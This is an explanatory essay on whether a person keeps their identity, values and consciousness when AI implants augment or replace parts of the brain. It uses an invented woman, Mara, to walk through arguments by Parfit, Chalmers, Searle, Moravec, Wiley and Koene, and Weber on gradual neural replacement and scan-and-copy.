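# Whether a person keeps their identity and values when AI augments or replaces their thinking

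## What it would mean for an augmented person to stay the same

AI can augment human thinking in many ways, from software that a person relies on to remember things to working artificial parts in the brain. Philosophers and scientists ask whether the person survives such changes, whether they still care about the same things, and whether their decisions are still their own. The question of survival is much older than computers. Plato argued in the *Phaedo* that a person can outlive the body because the person is a soul, and John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that a person extends back in time as far as their consciousness does. Brain implants have since made the question practical as well.

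Mara is an invented person who looks after her disabled brother and considers this the most important thing she does. First she lets an AI keep a record of her life and choose which memories to bring up when she needs them. Some years later she gets an implant that shares control of her movement and speech. It detects what she is trying to do or say, and an AI supplies the rest. Then surgeons start to replace parts of her brain with artificial circuits. The early circuits are functional isomorphs, meaning that their parts play exactly the same causal roles as those of the old tissue, whatever they are made of. Later circuits are upgrades that do things the tissue never did. In the end, nearly all of Mara's thinking is artificial.

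Is the woman at the end still Mara? Somebody who asks that could want to know any of three things:

- whether she is the same individual as the woman who first switched on the memory AI;
- whether she has the same values;
- whether her own values govern what she does.

People often run these together, but the answers can come apart.

A person's values can change while they remain the same individual. The British philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century who will inherit large estates and means to give them to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that gives the land away and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He also has her promise that if he later wants the land back, she will regard him as a different person. In middle age he does want it back. Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, replies that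 the husband has lost his socialism but not all of his memories, character traits and projects, and that the wife made her promise to the whole man, not only to the socialist in him. Similarly, Mara could wake after an upgrade, remember everything, and find that her brother bores her, without any doubt about who she is.

In the reverse case, a copy keeps a person's values but may not be that person. Parfit (1982), in *Personal Identity and Rationality*, describes a Replica who inherits all his memories and intentions, finishes his masterpiece and cares for his children. If the Replica exists before Parfit dies and can hear his last words, it is hard to believe that they are the same person. Likewise, if a clinic built a second Mara from a scan, the copy would be devoted to the brother, but the first Mara would still exist alongside her.

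A person can also keep both their identity and their values and still not act on those values. Erler and Müller (2025), in *The use and abuse of artificial intelligence (AI) for human enhancement*, discuss attackers who break into a brain implant and take control of the external device it commands or, if the implant also stimulates the brain, the signals it sends to the brain. Suppose an attacker makes Mara's speech implant tell her brother that she is not coming. She is the same woman and loves him as before, but her love had no part in what he heard. Erler and Müller also raise the less clear-cut possibility that an implant might act on an "automatic" thought that its user could barely control. The command would then have come from Mara's own brain, but it would still be doubtful whether her values had governed it.

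Anyone who says that Mara is "still in charge" after an upgrade also has to specify whether they mean Mara as she was before it or as she is now. If the upgrade changes what she cares about, and she then acts on her new concerns without interference, she is governed by her present values but not by her former ones.

### Being one individual and being alike

Numerical identity is being one and the same individual at two times. Qualitative identity is being alike in properties such as character, which twins or copies can share. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2011) gives the example of a woman of 50 who may resemble the girl she was at 15 in very few respects and still be that girl. Ordinary speech blurs the difference. In 1848 an explosion drove an iron rod through the head of Phineas Gage, a railway foreman in Vermont, and Shoemaker and Tobia recount in *Personal Identity* that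 he struck many people as different after he recovered. Saying that Gage was "no longer the same person" describes a change in what sort of person he was, and it makes sense only if he was still there to have changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* notes that all such remarks take numerical identity for granted.

Numerical identity has no degrees, and it is transitive, so if A is B and B is C, then A is C. Two perfect copies of Mara therefore could not both be Mara, because they would then be one woman rather than two.

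Psychological connectedness is the number and strength of direct psychological links between a person at one time and at another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* (2005) lists such links as memories of earlier experiences, intentions that the person later carries out, lasting beliefs, goals and desires, and similarity of character. Connectedness comes in degrees. Parfit observed that his links to himself in five minutes were not significantly closer than those to himself in five days, and perhaps no closer than those to himself in five years, but all of these were closer than those to himself in fifty years.

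Psychological continuity is an unbroken chain of strongly connected stages, even if the two ends share few direct links. Philosophers introduced the chain to answer an objection that Thomas Reid raised against Locke in the eighteenth century. In Reid's example, a boy steals apples. As an officer of forty he remembers the theft, and as a general of eighty he remembers being an officer but has forgotten the theft. If identity consisted in direct memory, the general would be the officer and the officer would be the boy, but the general would not be the boy, which is impossible. The chain avoids this contradiction because overlapping memories link all three.

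A person can remain psychologically continuous with her original self while losing most of her direct links to it. Suppose that Mara has 40 upgrades and that each leaves her with 95% of the direct links she still had to her original self, while each stage stays strongly connected to the next. Continuity holds from beginning to end, but after the last upgrade she has 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%, of the original links. The numbers are invented, but ordinary ageing also weakens direct links gradually while preserving continuity, so it is difficult to treat weak connectedness alone as proof that somebody has ceased to exist.

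The stricter definition in *Personal Identity* connects a later person to Mara only if the later mental states exist in large part because of her earlier ones. If Mara was patient before surgery and receives a circuit that the manufacturer had already set to a patient temperament, her new patience resembles the old patience but was not caused by it. If technicians instead measured her temperament and built the circuit to match, her old patience did help to cause the new, though by an unusual route. Philosophers disagree about whether such routes count. Sydney Shoemaker thought that copying all the contents of one brain into another could transfer the person, and Peter Unger disagreed.

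Value continuity is the degree to which a person's later values match their earlier ones, or developed from them through changes the earlier person would accept. The definition allows for acceptable change because people learn. Mara might decide, after long talks with her brother, that he wants independence more than care, and so stop running his life. Her earlier self could follow each step of that reasoning. Suppose instead that an upgrade meant to speed up her thinking also dulls her sympathy, and she sees less of him as a result. This is value drift, a change in what a person cares about that they neither chose nor reached by reasoning they would endorse. She might visit him less in both cases, so someone who only counted her visits could not tell which change had occurred.

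Mara's later approval cannot settle which of them took place either, since an upgrade that alters her values may also alter the standards she judges by. The earlier Mara's judgment avoids this problem, but she did not know what the later Mara has learned.

Value continuity overlaps with connectedness, since lasting goals and desires count toward both, but a person could score high on one and low on the other. The Russian kept much of his memory but lost the ideals he cared about most. Parfit's own account brings the two measures closer because, as the philosopher David Velleman notes in *Persons in Prospect*, it gives extra weight to links that involve features distinctive of a person or valued by that person in himself. The measures would still differ. If Mara prizes her sense of humour, losing it would weaken the weighted links but leave her just as devoted to her brother.

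### What survival might consist in

Philosophers have not agreed on what it takes for a person to go on existing. Their answers fall into four main families.

On psychological views, a later person is Mara if that person, and nobody else, is psychologically continuous with her. The "nobody else" condition prevents two copies from both being Mara. According to *Personal Identity*, most philosophers who have written on the subject since the early twentieth century have held some version of this view. Many versions allow, at least in principle, for a mind to move to artificial material.

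Biological views hold that each of us is a living organism and lasts as long as that organism does, whatever happens to the mind. A related view, which the philosopher Susan Schneider describes in Nautilus' *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019), holds that a person is the matter of their brain and body, so if their thinking were transferred to silicon, the thinker would no longer be the same person.

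Defenders of further-fact views hold that identity is something beyond body and psychology. Even if every memory and trait carried over, whether the result was Mara would be a separate question. Parfit rejected this view, but he thought nearly everyone is strongly inclined to believe it. People accept that there may be no answer to whether a much-altered nation is still the same nation, but they find it far harder to accept that "will I wake up?" may have no answer either.

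On no-self views, a person has no single lasting self that could survive or be lost. Cardiff University's *Choosing for changing selves I* finds a similar claim in David Hume and, on some contested readings, in the Buddhist doctrine of *anattā*. Schneider points out that someone who holds such a view might still want radical enhancement, for example because they would value a more intelligent successor.

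These theories answer only the question about the individual. A philosopher who thinks people are organisms can agree that Mara survived every operation and still say that she no longer cares about anything she used to care about.

### Handing over, coupling and replacement

Mara's history also involves three relations between a mind and a machine. In delegation, a person hands a task to the machine and takes the result. Erler and Müller's example is a calculator, which spares its user the arithmetic without making them any better at it. They contrast such tools with true enhancements, which change a person's own physical or cognitive functioning. In coupling, brain and machine run together and adjust to each other, so the output comes from both. A person and an AI so closely coupled that they make decisions together form a hybrid agent. The living brain is its biological component, and the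 artificial part is its AI component. In replacement, an artificial part does the work of tissue that is no longer there.

These cases differ in what Mara loses when the machine is switched off. If she has only handed over her records, she loses a service, though her own memory may have weakened from disuse. If she has the movement and speech implant, she loses what she and the AI did together but can still rely on her living brain. If circuits have replaced the brain tissue, she has nothing to fall back on.

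The boundaries are not sharp. Supporters of the extended mind thesis would already count Mara's memory AI as part of her mind if it is always at hand and she trusts it without checking. More invasive technology is also not always a greater threat to a person's control over their life, since someone can defer to an AI without having surgery. Erler and Müller describe a man, Theodore, who leaves his investments to a human or artificial adviser because he would rather spend his time on other things. He still sets the aims for his money. They worry more about someone who always defers to an AI on grave moral choices and can give no reasons except the AI's.

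Today's implants decode movement and speech or stimulate tissue, and none of them replaces general thinking. The best-documented speech user is Casey Harrell, who has ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Electrodes pick up the signals in his brain as he tries to talk, and software turns them into words. His thinking remained clear, according to NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak*. He used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours, and it reached 99% accuracy in controlled tests, according to *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026). By November 2026, UC Davis researchers had also turned a man's brain signals directly into intelligible speech and enabled a trained singer with ALS to sing a scale, according to *Brain implants give ALS patients the voice to speak and sing* (The Straits Times, 2026). Neuralink,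 whose implant translates intended movements into computer commands, had worked with more than 30 participants by the time US regulators cleared its first pivotal trial that month, but the device remains investigational, according to Silverman's *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. Other devices stimulate the nervous system. *Closed-loop neuromodulation* (Miao, 2026) reviews stimulation that adapts to the body's own signals as a treatment for epilepsy, depression, chronic pain and movement disorders, and calls its use to improve cognition in healthy people exploratory. An AI-guided device for memory loss is still in development at the University of Pennsylvania, according to *A 'breakthrough' to restore memory* (Penn Today, 2026). Patient numbers are small throughout, and *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Tu, 2026)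 warns that long-term follow-up is incomplete. Claims about Mara's memory AI and her shared control of speech and movement can therefore draw on experiments with living people, but those about her duplicate circuits and upgrades rest mainly on thought experiments, with brain injury and brain surgery as the nearest real cases.

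## Whether consciousness survives neuron-by-neuron replacement

Since about 1980, philosophers have imagined a surgeon replacing a patient's neurons with electronic ones, a few at a time, while she stays awake and keeps talking. They ask whether she would still be conscious at the end, meaning that seeing, hurting and thinking would still feel like something to her. In *Mind Uploading*, David Chalmers (2014) treats this as a question of survival, because if the resulting machine behaved like her but felt nothing, she would arguably no longer exist. If it did feel something, whether it was the same person would be a further question.

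### How the operation works

The roboticist Hans Moravec published the best-known version in his book *Mind Children* (1988). He hoped that people could move into machines and so keep up with them. In an article adapted from the book, Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, dreaded a long life spent "staring stupidly at our ultra-intelligent machines". Moravec, in *Dualism Through Reductionism*, has a robot surgeon work through the brain in clumps of about 100 neurons:

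1. The surgeon scans a clump and writes a program that models its behaviour.
2. Fine connections feed the program the same inputs as the clump, and the surgeon and the patient check the simulation's accuracy.
3. The surgeon fits tiny relays around the clump and hands the patient a button. While she presses it, the program does the clump's work. She presses it, lets go and presses again, and should notice no difference.
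4. The surgeon makes the switch permanent, removes the clump and moves on to the next.

Chalmers (1995) describes a finer-grained procedure in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*. A tiny device attaches itself to one neuron, learns how the neuron's outputs depend on its inputs and which other neurons it connects to, takes its place, and moves to the next. At first each artificial neuron has to convert between its neighbours' electrical and chemical signals and its own digital ones. Once two neighbours are both artificial, they can exchange digital signals directly. Within the replaced region, the old chemistry then remains only at the edges, and it eventually disappears.

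Chalmers defines a system's functional organisation as its components, the states each can be in, and the rules by which each component's next state and the system's outputs depend on earlier states and inputs. The new parts preserve this organisation. Two systems are functional isomorphs if they share it and are in corresponding states when compared, so Mara asleep is not a functional isomorph of Mara awake. The description must be detailed enough to determine everything the system is disposed to do. For a brain, describing it at the level of single neurons is probably enough.

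Chalmers claims that any system with the same functional organization as a conscious one has exactly the same kind of experience. He means this as a claim about how nature works, and argues that the alternatives are implausible rather than contradictory.

### Sudden loss, fading or persistence

Suppose he is wrong, and an all-silicon isomorph of Mara would feel nothing. A long series of cases, each with one more artificial neuron than the last, connects the living Mara to this machine. Along the series, her experience must either stop at a single step or fade over many. If neither can happen, the supposition is false and her experience persists throughout.

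If experience stopped at a single step, replacing one neuron could end a whole field of vivid experience, and a surgeon could turn that experience on and off by swapping the neuron back and forth. Chalmers objects that no known law of nature contains a jump like this, and that any particular place for it, such as 25% or 50% silicon, would be arbitrary. One can also divide the decisive step into ten smaller ones and ask again which of them mattered. Either the loss is gradual, or it depends on some tiny part of one cell.

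Chalmers argues against fading by imagining Joe, who is halfway through the series and watching a basketball game. The original person would see bright red and yellow uniforms, hear a roaring crowd and have a throbbing headache, but Joe experiences only tepid pink, a distant rumble and the mildest twinge. Joe's functional organisation has not changed, so he still exclaims at the bright uniforms and complains about the noise. He also believes what he says, at least if belief depends on how the brain functions. He is conscious and reasons as well as anyone, yet he is wrong about almost everything he is experiencing. When people fall asleep, by contrast, their functioning declines along with their experience, and they do not keep insisting that they are wide awake. Chalmers concludes that persistence is by far the most plausible outcome.

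Chalmers allows that consciousness could have a grey area, but he objects to what people in it would have to be like. Some critics therefore misdescribe his argument when they treat it as the trick of removing a heap of sand one grain at a time and insisting that a heap always remains.

### Dancing qualia

Even if the silicon Mara is conscious, she might see blue where the living Mara saw red. The argument about Joe cannot rule this out, because the people in between could see purple without being mistaken about how vivid or varied their colours were. Chalmers therefore added a second argument about "qualia", the felt qualities of experience.

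If surgeons replace the brain 10% at a time and experience goes from red at the start to blue at the end, some neighbouring stages must differ enough for one person to notice, since ten unnoticeable changes could not add up to so large a shift. The surgeons could then build the silicon circuit that distinguishes those two stages and install it next to its neural counterpart, with a switch to choose which one drives the rest of the brain. If somebody flips the switch back and forth while Mara looks at an apple, it should alternate between red and blue for her. But the rest of her brain receives the same signals either way, so she does not startle, remark on the change or form any new belief. Chalmers finds it extremely implausible that an attentive, rational person could miss such a change.

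He limits the switch to a small part of the brain because, if it exchanged half of her brain, one could say that each flip created a new person, who would have no earlier colour to compare. He concedes that the argument cannot exclude very slight differences, such as a shift between two neighbouring shades of dark red. He originally thought this argument the stronger of the two, but *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (Mogensen, 2025) notes that he now puts more weight on the fading argument.

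Chalmers suggests that if somebody ran the experiment on him, he would report an unbroken red, and that this evidence would be hard to dispute. But the report would be weak evidence, because two circuits with the same function must produce the same report whether or not the colour changes. Moravec's button has the same defect. Both arguments therefore assume that a healthy mind cannot be badly wrong about its own experience, which the operation itself could not test.

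### Searle's patient and people who deny their blindness

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, John Searle imagined an operation in which the patient notices her consciousness fading. Doctors put silicon chips into her failing visual cortex. When they hold up a red object, she wants to cry out that she is going blind, but she hears her own voice say, "I see a red object in front of me." As the chips spread, her experience shrinks to nothing while her behaviour stays normal. In a second version, her mental life continues unchanged, and in a third, it continues while her body becomes paralysed. Searle used these three conceivable cases to show that consciousness and behaviour are distinct. He thought it empirically absurd that silicon could duplicate everything neurons do.

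Chalmers replies that the patient could not feel this horror in his own version of the case. Her remaining neurons behave just as they would have without the chips, when they would have supported the thought that this was a nice basketball game, and the chips do the work of the neurons they replaced. Nothing in her brain corresponds to the new thought that she is going blind, so that thought would have to occur independently of her brain.

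This is a good reply when every part has an exact duplicate, but it is weaker against the case Searle described, where the chips reproduce the input and output of the nervous system as a whole. Such chips could be organised quite differently inside, and a patient whose inner workings had changed might well have new thoughts that never affected what she said.

People with Anton syndrome are blind but insist that they can see. Their cases refute any unqualified claim that a conscious person could not be so mistaken about their own sight, so Chalmers restricts his claim to rational people whose cognitive mechanisms are unimpaired. He points out that blindness deniers confabulate, while Joe has no such symptoms. The patients also fail ordinary tests of vision, all of which Joe would pass.

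Mogensen reports an objection to this restriction from the philosopher Ned Block, who says that Joe does have a malfunction, because he has completely lost the ability to observe his own experience. Calling Joe healthy because his functional organisation is normal assumes that only functional organisation counts, which is the point in dispute. The clinical evidence cannot settle the matter. Every known person who denies being blind has some functional damage, but no test of behaviour would reveal an equally mistaken person whose function was normal.

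### Why the hardware might matter

On biological theories of consciousness, experience requires living tissue, or some particular kind of it. Defenders of these theories could accept that Joe is deluded, but Mogensen offers them a way to avoid this. If someone gradually replaces tiny pieces of a bronze statue of Aristotle with gold while keeping its shape, at some point there is no fact about whether it is still a bronze of Aristotle, but it is never a bronze of anybody else. Similarly, if Mara's experience of the game is identical to a certain pattern of brain activity, the pattern stays the same as silicon replaces her neurons, but it becomes indeterminate whether it is still brain activity. Halfway along, it is therefore indeterminate whether she is having the original vivid experience, but she is definitely not having a dim one. So at no stage is she both definitely conscious and mistaken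 about her experience.

A difficulty arises if surgeons replace only the neurons that handle a person's vision. One would then expect her to have normal hearing, normal pain and no visual experience, yet insist that she can see. To rule out this case, Mogensen has to assume holism, the view that the parts of an experience are conscious only because they belong to a conscious whole. On this view, the remaining tissue could not keep its share of her experience on its own. Holism is controversial, though Chalmers accepts it with some caveats. One leading reason to reject it is the theory that activity in a small region at the back of the brain is enough for visual experience. But such activity might never reach the systems that produce reports, in which case even healthy people could be wrong about what they experience. Either way, the argument from fading is somewhat weaker.

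Integrated information theory also implies that the hardware matters, though it need not be alive. It holds that consciousness depends on how strongly a system's physical parts influence one another as a whole, a quantity written Φ. Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, note that standard computers are thought to lack the physical causal structure that high Φ requires. The result of the operation could therefore depend on how the neurons are replaced. In Moravec's version, programs on a computer beside the patient take over the neurons' work, and the computer's circuits need not be connected like a brain's. Replacing each neuron with its own chip, connected as the neuron was, might preserve much more of the causal structure. A supporter of the theory who says that Moravec's patient loses consciousness must still accept that the patient will sincerely deny losing it.

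Bekkers and Ciaunica reject the replacement argument because of a metaphysical view they call biological idealism. It holds that experience is a basic feature of reality, and that an individual subject exists only where a living system continually produces its own parts and maintains its own boundary. On this view, a chip can copy a neuron's signals but does not produce or maintain itself, so each replacement removes part of the subject. They predict progressive depersonalisation, in which the patient's thoughts feel increasingly "mechanized" or "foreign" until only a speaking automaton remains.

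They cite artificial limbs as partial support. Between 90% and 98% of amputees feel a phantom limb, and one prosthesis user compared wearing the device to "fitting a dead thing to your live body". This is poor evidence about exact duplicates, because a prosthetic arm does not send the body the signals that a living arm does, and its users can say that it feels strange. An exact duplicate would, by hypothesis, send the same signals as the original, and its user would not report any strangeness.

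The prediction is also harder to test than Bekkers and Ciaunica suggest. They would count unchanged behaviour and self-reports after full replacement as evidence against their view. But exact duplication guarantees that result even on their own account, which says that behaviour survives while experience fades. They also present the replacement argument as a simple induction, in which each step is negligible and so the total is too. But Chalmers specifically argues against experience fading gradually while behaviour stays the same.

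Functionalists, who hold that causal organisation is what matters for consciousness, have two further replies. Bekkers and Ciaunica object that a perfect simulation of a storm does not get the computer wet. Chalmers agrees about storms but notes that a simulated computer really is a computer, so the question is whether consciousness is more like a storm or a computer. He also points out that nobody can explain how neurons produce experience either, and that we know of no principled difference that would favour them over silicon. This is a fair reply to anyone who merely finds conscious silicon bizarre, but it does not show that no such difference exists. Vasilyev (2021), in *Human Mind and Its Carriers*, finds Searle's case unconvincing and thinks Chalmers's depends on a hidden premise that only contested theories of mind could support. He concludes that nobody can currently predict what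 gradual replacement would do to a person.

### Duplicates and upgrades

All of this assumes that each new part does exactly what the old part did, which may be impossible. Neurons respond to chemicals as well as electrical pulses, other brain cells may contribute, and some biologically minded philosophers doubt that anything except living tissue could play the same role in full detail. Chalmers accepts that if silicon could not do a neuron's job, there would be no silicon isomorphs and his principle would not apply to silicon. His claim is about what such isomorphs would experience if they existed.

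Exact duplicates would be of little use to people who want augmentation, since a perfect copy of Mara's memory circuits would forget whatever the old ones forgot. In *My Brain, My Mind, and I*, Hauskeller (2012) recounts the inventor Ray Kurzweil's example of a man called Jack, who adds hearing, vision and memory implants that are better than his natural equipment before he replaces his whole brain. Moravec starts with copying but adds improvements. His surgeon occasionally merges several simulated clumps into one more efficient program. After the transfer, the patient speeds up her thinking a thousandfold and can then inspect and rewrite her own program.

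These changes depart from duplication to different degrees. A merged program may still have the same inputs and outputs as the old clumps, but it loses their internal organisation, and the more the surgeon merges, the closer the case comes to Searle's. A uniform increase in speed changes only the timing of the pattern. Chalmers admits that a much faster circuit could not simply take over in a normal brain, so his switch does not directly test this case, but he thinks it would be arbitrary if speed alone changed what somebody felt. A redesigned memory or planning system changes the organisation itself, so Joe's predicament no longer follows. If the upgrade dimmed Mara's experience, her functioning would have changed too, as it does when she falls asleep, and she might notice.

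If the argument succeeds, it still shows that silicon as such is no obstacle to consciousness, and that an upgraded Mara would feel whatever a living brain with the same new organisation would feel. Her doctors could then ignore the material and concentrate on the design, but the argument does not establish which designs produce experience. Mogensen cites evidence that conscious experience in humans involves activity that binds together groups of neurons across the brain. An upgrade might divide that work among fast modules that barely communicate, and perform better on every task. The doctors would need a theory of consciousness to know whether anyone was still conscious, because adding the modules one at a time would not settle it.

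Surgeons could also separate the two risks by installing exact duplicates first and upgrading them later. Moravec's button would be more useful at the second stage, because Mara is bound to say that nothing has changed after receiving exact duplicates. After an upgrade, she could say that colours had gone flat or that pain no longer hurt, and her doctors could reverse the change. If she said that all was well, that would be weaker evidence than a complaint, because the upgrade might have damaged both her experience and her ability to judge it. Blindness denial shows that both can fail at once, so her doctors would have to test her self-knowledge separately from the skill they had improved.

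## Whether the person survives gradual replacement

Suppose Mara's duplicate circuits do preserve consciousness, so that after the last operation somebody wakes up with her memories and feels just as she would have felt. That person might still not be Mara. Chalmers points out that if somebody killed him and spared a twin with exactly the same organisation, he would be dead. So having the same organisation is not enough to make somebody the same person. How the later brain came from the earlier one must also matter.

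### Two arguments about Dave

Chalmers defends survival with the case of Dave. Every month, surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain with a silicon circuit that works exactly as the old tissue did, and after 100 months no tissue remains. The argument has two premises:

1. Each month, the person who leaves the operating theatre is the same individual as the person who entered it.
2. If that is true every month, the person who leaves after the hundredth operation is Dave.

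It follows that Dave survives with a silicon brain. The second premise rests on the transitivity of identity, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject the first premise and say that one of the operations ended Dave's life. Chalmers would then split that operation into smaller ones, as he did with consciousness, until the critic has to say that replacing a single neuron killed Dave. But neurons die in everyone's brain, so if a change to one neuron can be fatal, people may be dying all the time without anybody noticing.

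He adds an argument for patients who stay conscious during the replacement. Swapping a few neurons does not interrupt their experience from one moment to the next, so their experience is continuous over the whole process and forms a single stream, which belongs to one person throughout. But survival cannot require an unbroken stream. Wiley (2019), in *The Stream of Consciousness and Personal Identity*, points out that sleep, fainting and general anaesthesia all break the stream of waking thought, and nobody worries that a new person wakes up. If the single-stream argument works, staying awake is enough for survival, but Mara might also survive operations she slept through.

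The opposing argument concerns scan-and-copy, in which a machine records the whole brain and technicians make a duplicate from the recording. Suppose that a scanner does this without harming Dave. There are now two conscious people, BioDave with the old brain and DigiDave in a computer. Chalmers sets out the case against survival like this:

1. When the scan leaves the old brain intact, DigiDave is not Dave.
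2. If DigiDave is not Dave in that case, he is not Dave when the scan destroys the old brain either.

A destructive scan would then kill Dave and leave a digital twin in his place. The first premise fits the natural thought that BioDave is Dave and so keeps his possessions and friends. The second is plausible because it would be odd if destroying a brain in another room were enough to make DigiDave Dave.

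Some philosophers accept that oddity and hold that a person survives as whoever is most closely related to them afterwards. That would be BioDave if he exists, and otherwise DigiDave. One could also insist that DigiDave is Dave even when both exist, but BioDave has at least as good a claim, and if both are Dave, then one person has different thoughts in different places. Chalmers thinks the best reply is to treat the scan as a division, in which Dave survives as both men without being identical to either. This assumes that survival can matter without identity.

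One could accept both original arguments, because one concerns slow replacement and the other scanning. They conflict when Chalmers speeds up the replacement. If Dave survives replacement over years, it is hard to see why he would not survive it over hours, minutes or seconds. In the fastest case, surgeons replace the whole brain at once, and Chalmers takes the result to be DigiDave. His instincts favour survival even then, but he would hesitate before a destructive scan. He is reasonably confident that people would survive the gradual procedure.

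### Small steps and the heap paradox

The argument about the hundred operations has the same form as the old paradox of the heap. Ten thousand grains of sand make a heap, and removing one grain from a heap always seems to leave a heap. But applying that rule 9,999 times leads to the false conclusion that a single grain is a heap, even though every step looks harmless. Similarly, although each of Dave's operations looks harmless, this does not prove that he survives all of them.

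Someone who thinks Dave dies could say that there is a sharp boundary, so that he survives the fifty-second operation, for example, but the fifty-third kills him. Some philosophers defend sharp boundaries even for heaps, and add that nobody can know where they are. Experiments would not locate Dave's boundary. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, observes that every patient in a similar series would wake up inclined to believe that he was the original.

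Another possibility is that survival comes in degrees. Dave survives the first operation almost completely but survives less after each later one, so the surgeons kill him slowly. Chalmers objects that the ordinary replacement of matter in the brain might then be slowly killing everyone too. Talking about survival this way would also depart from medical practice. Surgeons sometimes remove half of a patient's brain to treat epilepsy, and *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* (Wiley and Koene, 2016) notes that doctors and families say the patient survived, without adding "partially".

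Or it could be indeterminate whether the man somewhere in the middle of the series is Dave. Weber, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, suggests that people find this hard to accept about themselves because they imagine their own future from the inside. Nobody can imagine a borderline case of having an experience, but that doesn't make borderline survival impossible.

Someone who wants to avoid all of these can accept that every man in the series is Dave. The two ends of the series may not differ in the way a heap clearly differs from a grain. Parfit thinks most people find that answer the least implausible when surgeons replace cells with exact duplicates. His combined spectrum is a range of cases in which that answer is not available.

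The combined spectrum is a range of possible operations on Parfit himself. In the first, the surgeons do nothing. In the second, they replace a few of his cells with cells more like those of the film star Greta Garbo at the age of 30, and the patient wakes up with some apparent memories of her life and a new enjoyment of acting. In later operations they replace more cells, and the patient is less like Parfit and more like Garbo. In the last, they destroy his brain and body and build an exact replica of Garbo out of new matter.

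The woman at the far end has no connection to Parfit, so she is clearly not him. Either replacing a few more cells at some point determines whether he survives, or the question "would it be me?" has no answer in the central cases. Parfit accepts the second option and calls this an "empty question". In his view, someone who knew exactly which cells the surgeons had replaced and which memories remained would have nothing further to find out.

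A soul could provide a sharp boundary. Parfit argues that if people's psychology depended on a soul, surgeons could replace much of a brain and find the patient unchanged, until at some critical point the whole psychology changed at once. The evidence suggests instead that a person's psychology depends on the brain and can disappear bit by bit. One could also choose a boundary, but the choice would be arbitrary. Parfit thinks it would be irrational to regard the last case on one side as good as ordinary survival and the next case as bad as death.

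Conventionalists give such choices more weight because they think people's attitudes or practices help determine who survives. *Conventionalist Accounts of Personal Identity Over Time* (2024) distinguishes this position from the view that survival can be indeterminate, and separates its private versions from its public ones. On a public version, Mara might survive partly because her community kept treating her as Mara.

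As long as Mara receives only exact duplicates, her psychology does not change and she is in Dave's position. Upgrades change her psychology as well as her brain, which brings her closer to Parfit's combined spectrum. But Parfit's cases are alternative single operations on the same man, while Mara goes through her changes one after another and lives with each before the next. Chalmers thinks it reasonable to say that a person survives such an overhaul if every stage has reasonable psychological continuity with the stage before. By that test, Mara would survive even the 40 upgrades that left her with about 13% of her original links. The continuity between stages would be weaker, though, if her new traits came ready-made from a manufacturer, as the apparent memories in Parfit's cases come from Garbo.

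### Fast and slow replacement

Wiley and Koene argue that it is inconsistent to trust gradual replacement but reject scan-and-copy. To make the comparison fair, they assume that both procedures produce the same brain of artificial neurons, down to the last atom. They connect the two through an intermediate case in which tiny devices learn the behaviour of every neuron in a living brain, then replace all the neurons at once when somebody flips a master switch.

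Replacement could happen at any speed between the slow procedure and the instant master switch. The operation takes about 1,000 days at 1,000 neurons a second, 100 days at 10,000, and one day at a million. If the slow patient survives and the instant patient does not, then either patients start to die at some exact speed, or the original person blends gradually into a new one as the speed increases. Wiley and Koene find neither idea believable, because the finished brain is the same at every speed and no test could detect the difference.

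Wiley and Koene then use a spectrum of distances to connect the master switch to scan-and-copy. A device cannot occupy the same place as its neuron, so the neuron's function moves roughly 10 to 100 microns when the device takes over. Building the new brain on the other side of the room seems only to increase that distance. They add that the moves total hundreds or even thousands of kilometres over a whole brain. This total proves little, because 50,000 people in a stadium could each move half a metre, or 25 kilometres in all, without the crowd leaving the stadium.

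Wiley and Koene deny relying on a heap paradox. Everyone agrees that a heap differs from a grain, they say, whereas the dispute here is about whether slow and instant replacement differ at all. This is a fair answer to a critic who dismisses their argument as a mere paradox. But a heap and a grain differ even though nobody can find a natural boundary between them, so the lack of a boundary between slow and instant replacement does not show that they are equivalent. Wiley and Koene's remaining argument is that it is simpler not to link identity to speed without some reason to think that speed matters.

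### Why the old parts might matter

Weber looks for such a reason in ordinary objects. A car remains the same car when a mechanic replaces a faulty part. If the mechanic threw away every part overnight and assembled the same model from new ones, the owner would have a different car. Weber explains the difference by immanent causation, in which a thing's earlier states cause its own later states. A ball is red and round today largely because it was red and round yesterday. If one of Michelangelo's statues crumbled and somebody put all the original matter back exactly as it was, the result would be a replica, because immanent causation would not connect it to the original statue.

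He illustrates the effect of speed with an object that has 100 parts, all of which contribute equally to its next state. A new part takes some time to become incorporated, say three days, and then counts as an old part. Suppose that somebody replaces one part a day. After ten days they have installed ten parts, of which seven are incorporated and three are still new. Old parts therefore make up 97 of the 100 that cause the object's next state. Faster replacement lowers the figure:

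| Speed of replacement | Parts replaced so far | Parts still new | Old parts' share in causing the next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 a day, after ten days | 10 | 3 | 97% |
| 5 a day, after ten days | 50 | 15 | 85% |
| 10 a day, after ten days | 100 | 30 | 70% |
| All at once | 100 | 100 | 0% |

If ten parts are replaced each day, none of the original parts is left by the tenth day, but 70 of the replacements have been in place long enough to count as old.

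Suppose Mara is thinking about her brother while surgeons install one circuit. Signals from the neurons and older circuits around it determine whether it fires. Her brain's earlier state therefore helps produce the state of the new part, which will soon help produce the states of later ones. If the surgeons replace everything at once, no old part is left to send signals. The new circuits start in whatever states the technicians gave them and then act only on one another. Weber would say that gradual replacement leaves Mara with one brain that changes its material, while instant replacement destroys her brain and puts a second one in its place.

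His argument about people then runs as follows:

1. Gradual replacement involves a high degree of immanent causation, and instant replacement and scan-and-copy involve a low one.
2. Because of this, the person's brain continues to exist in gradual replacement but not in the other two.
3. A person can survive only if their brain and its functions continue.

Weber concludes that people can survive gradual replacement but not either of the faster procedures. His reason for treating the procedures differently is principled. It also weakens the appeal to identical finished brains, since whether a car is still the old one depends on its history, which inspecting the finished car would not reveal.

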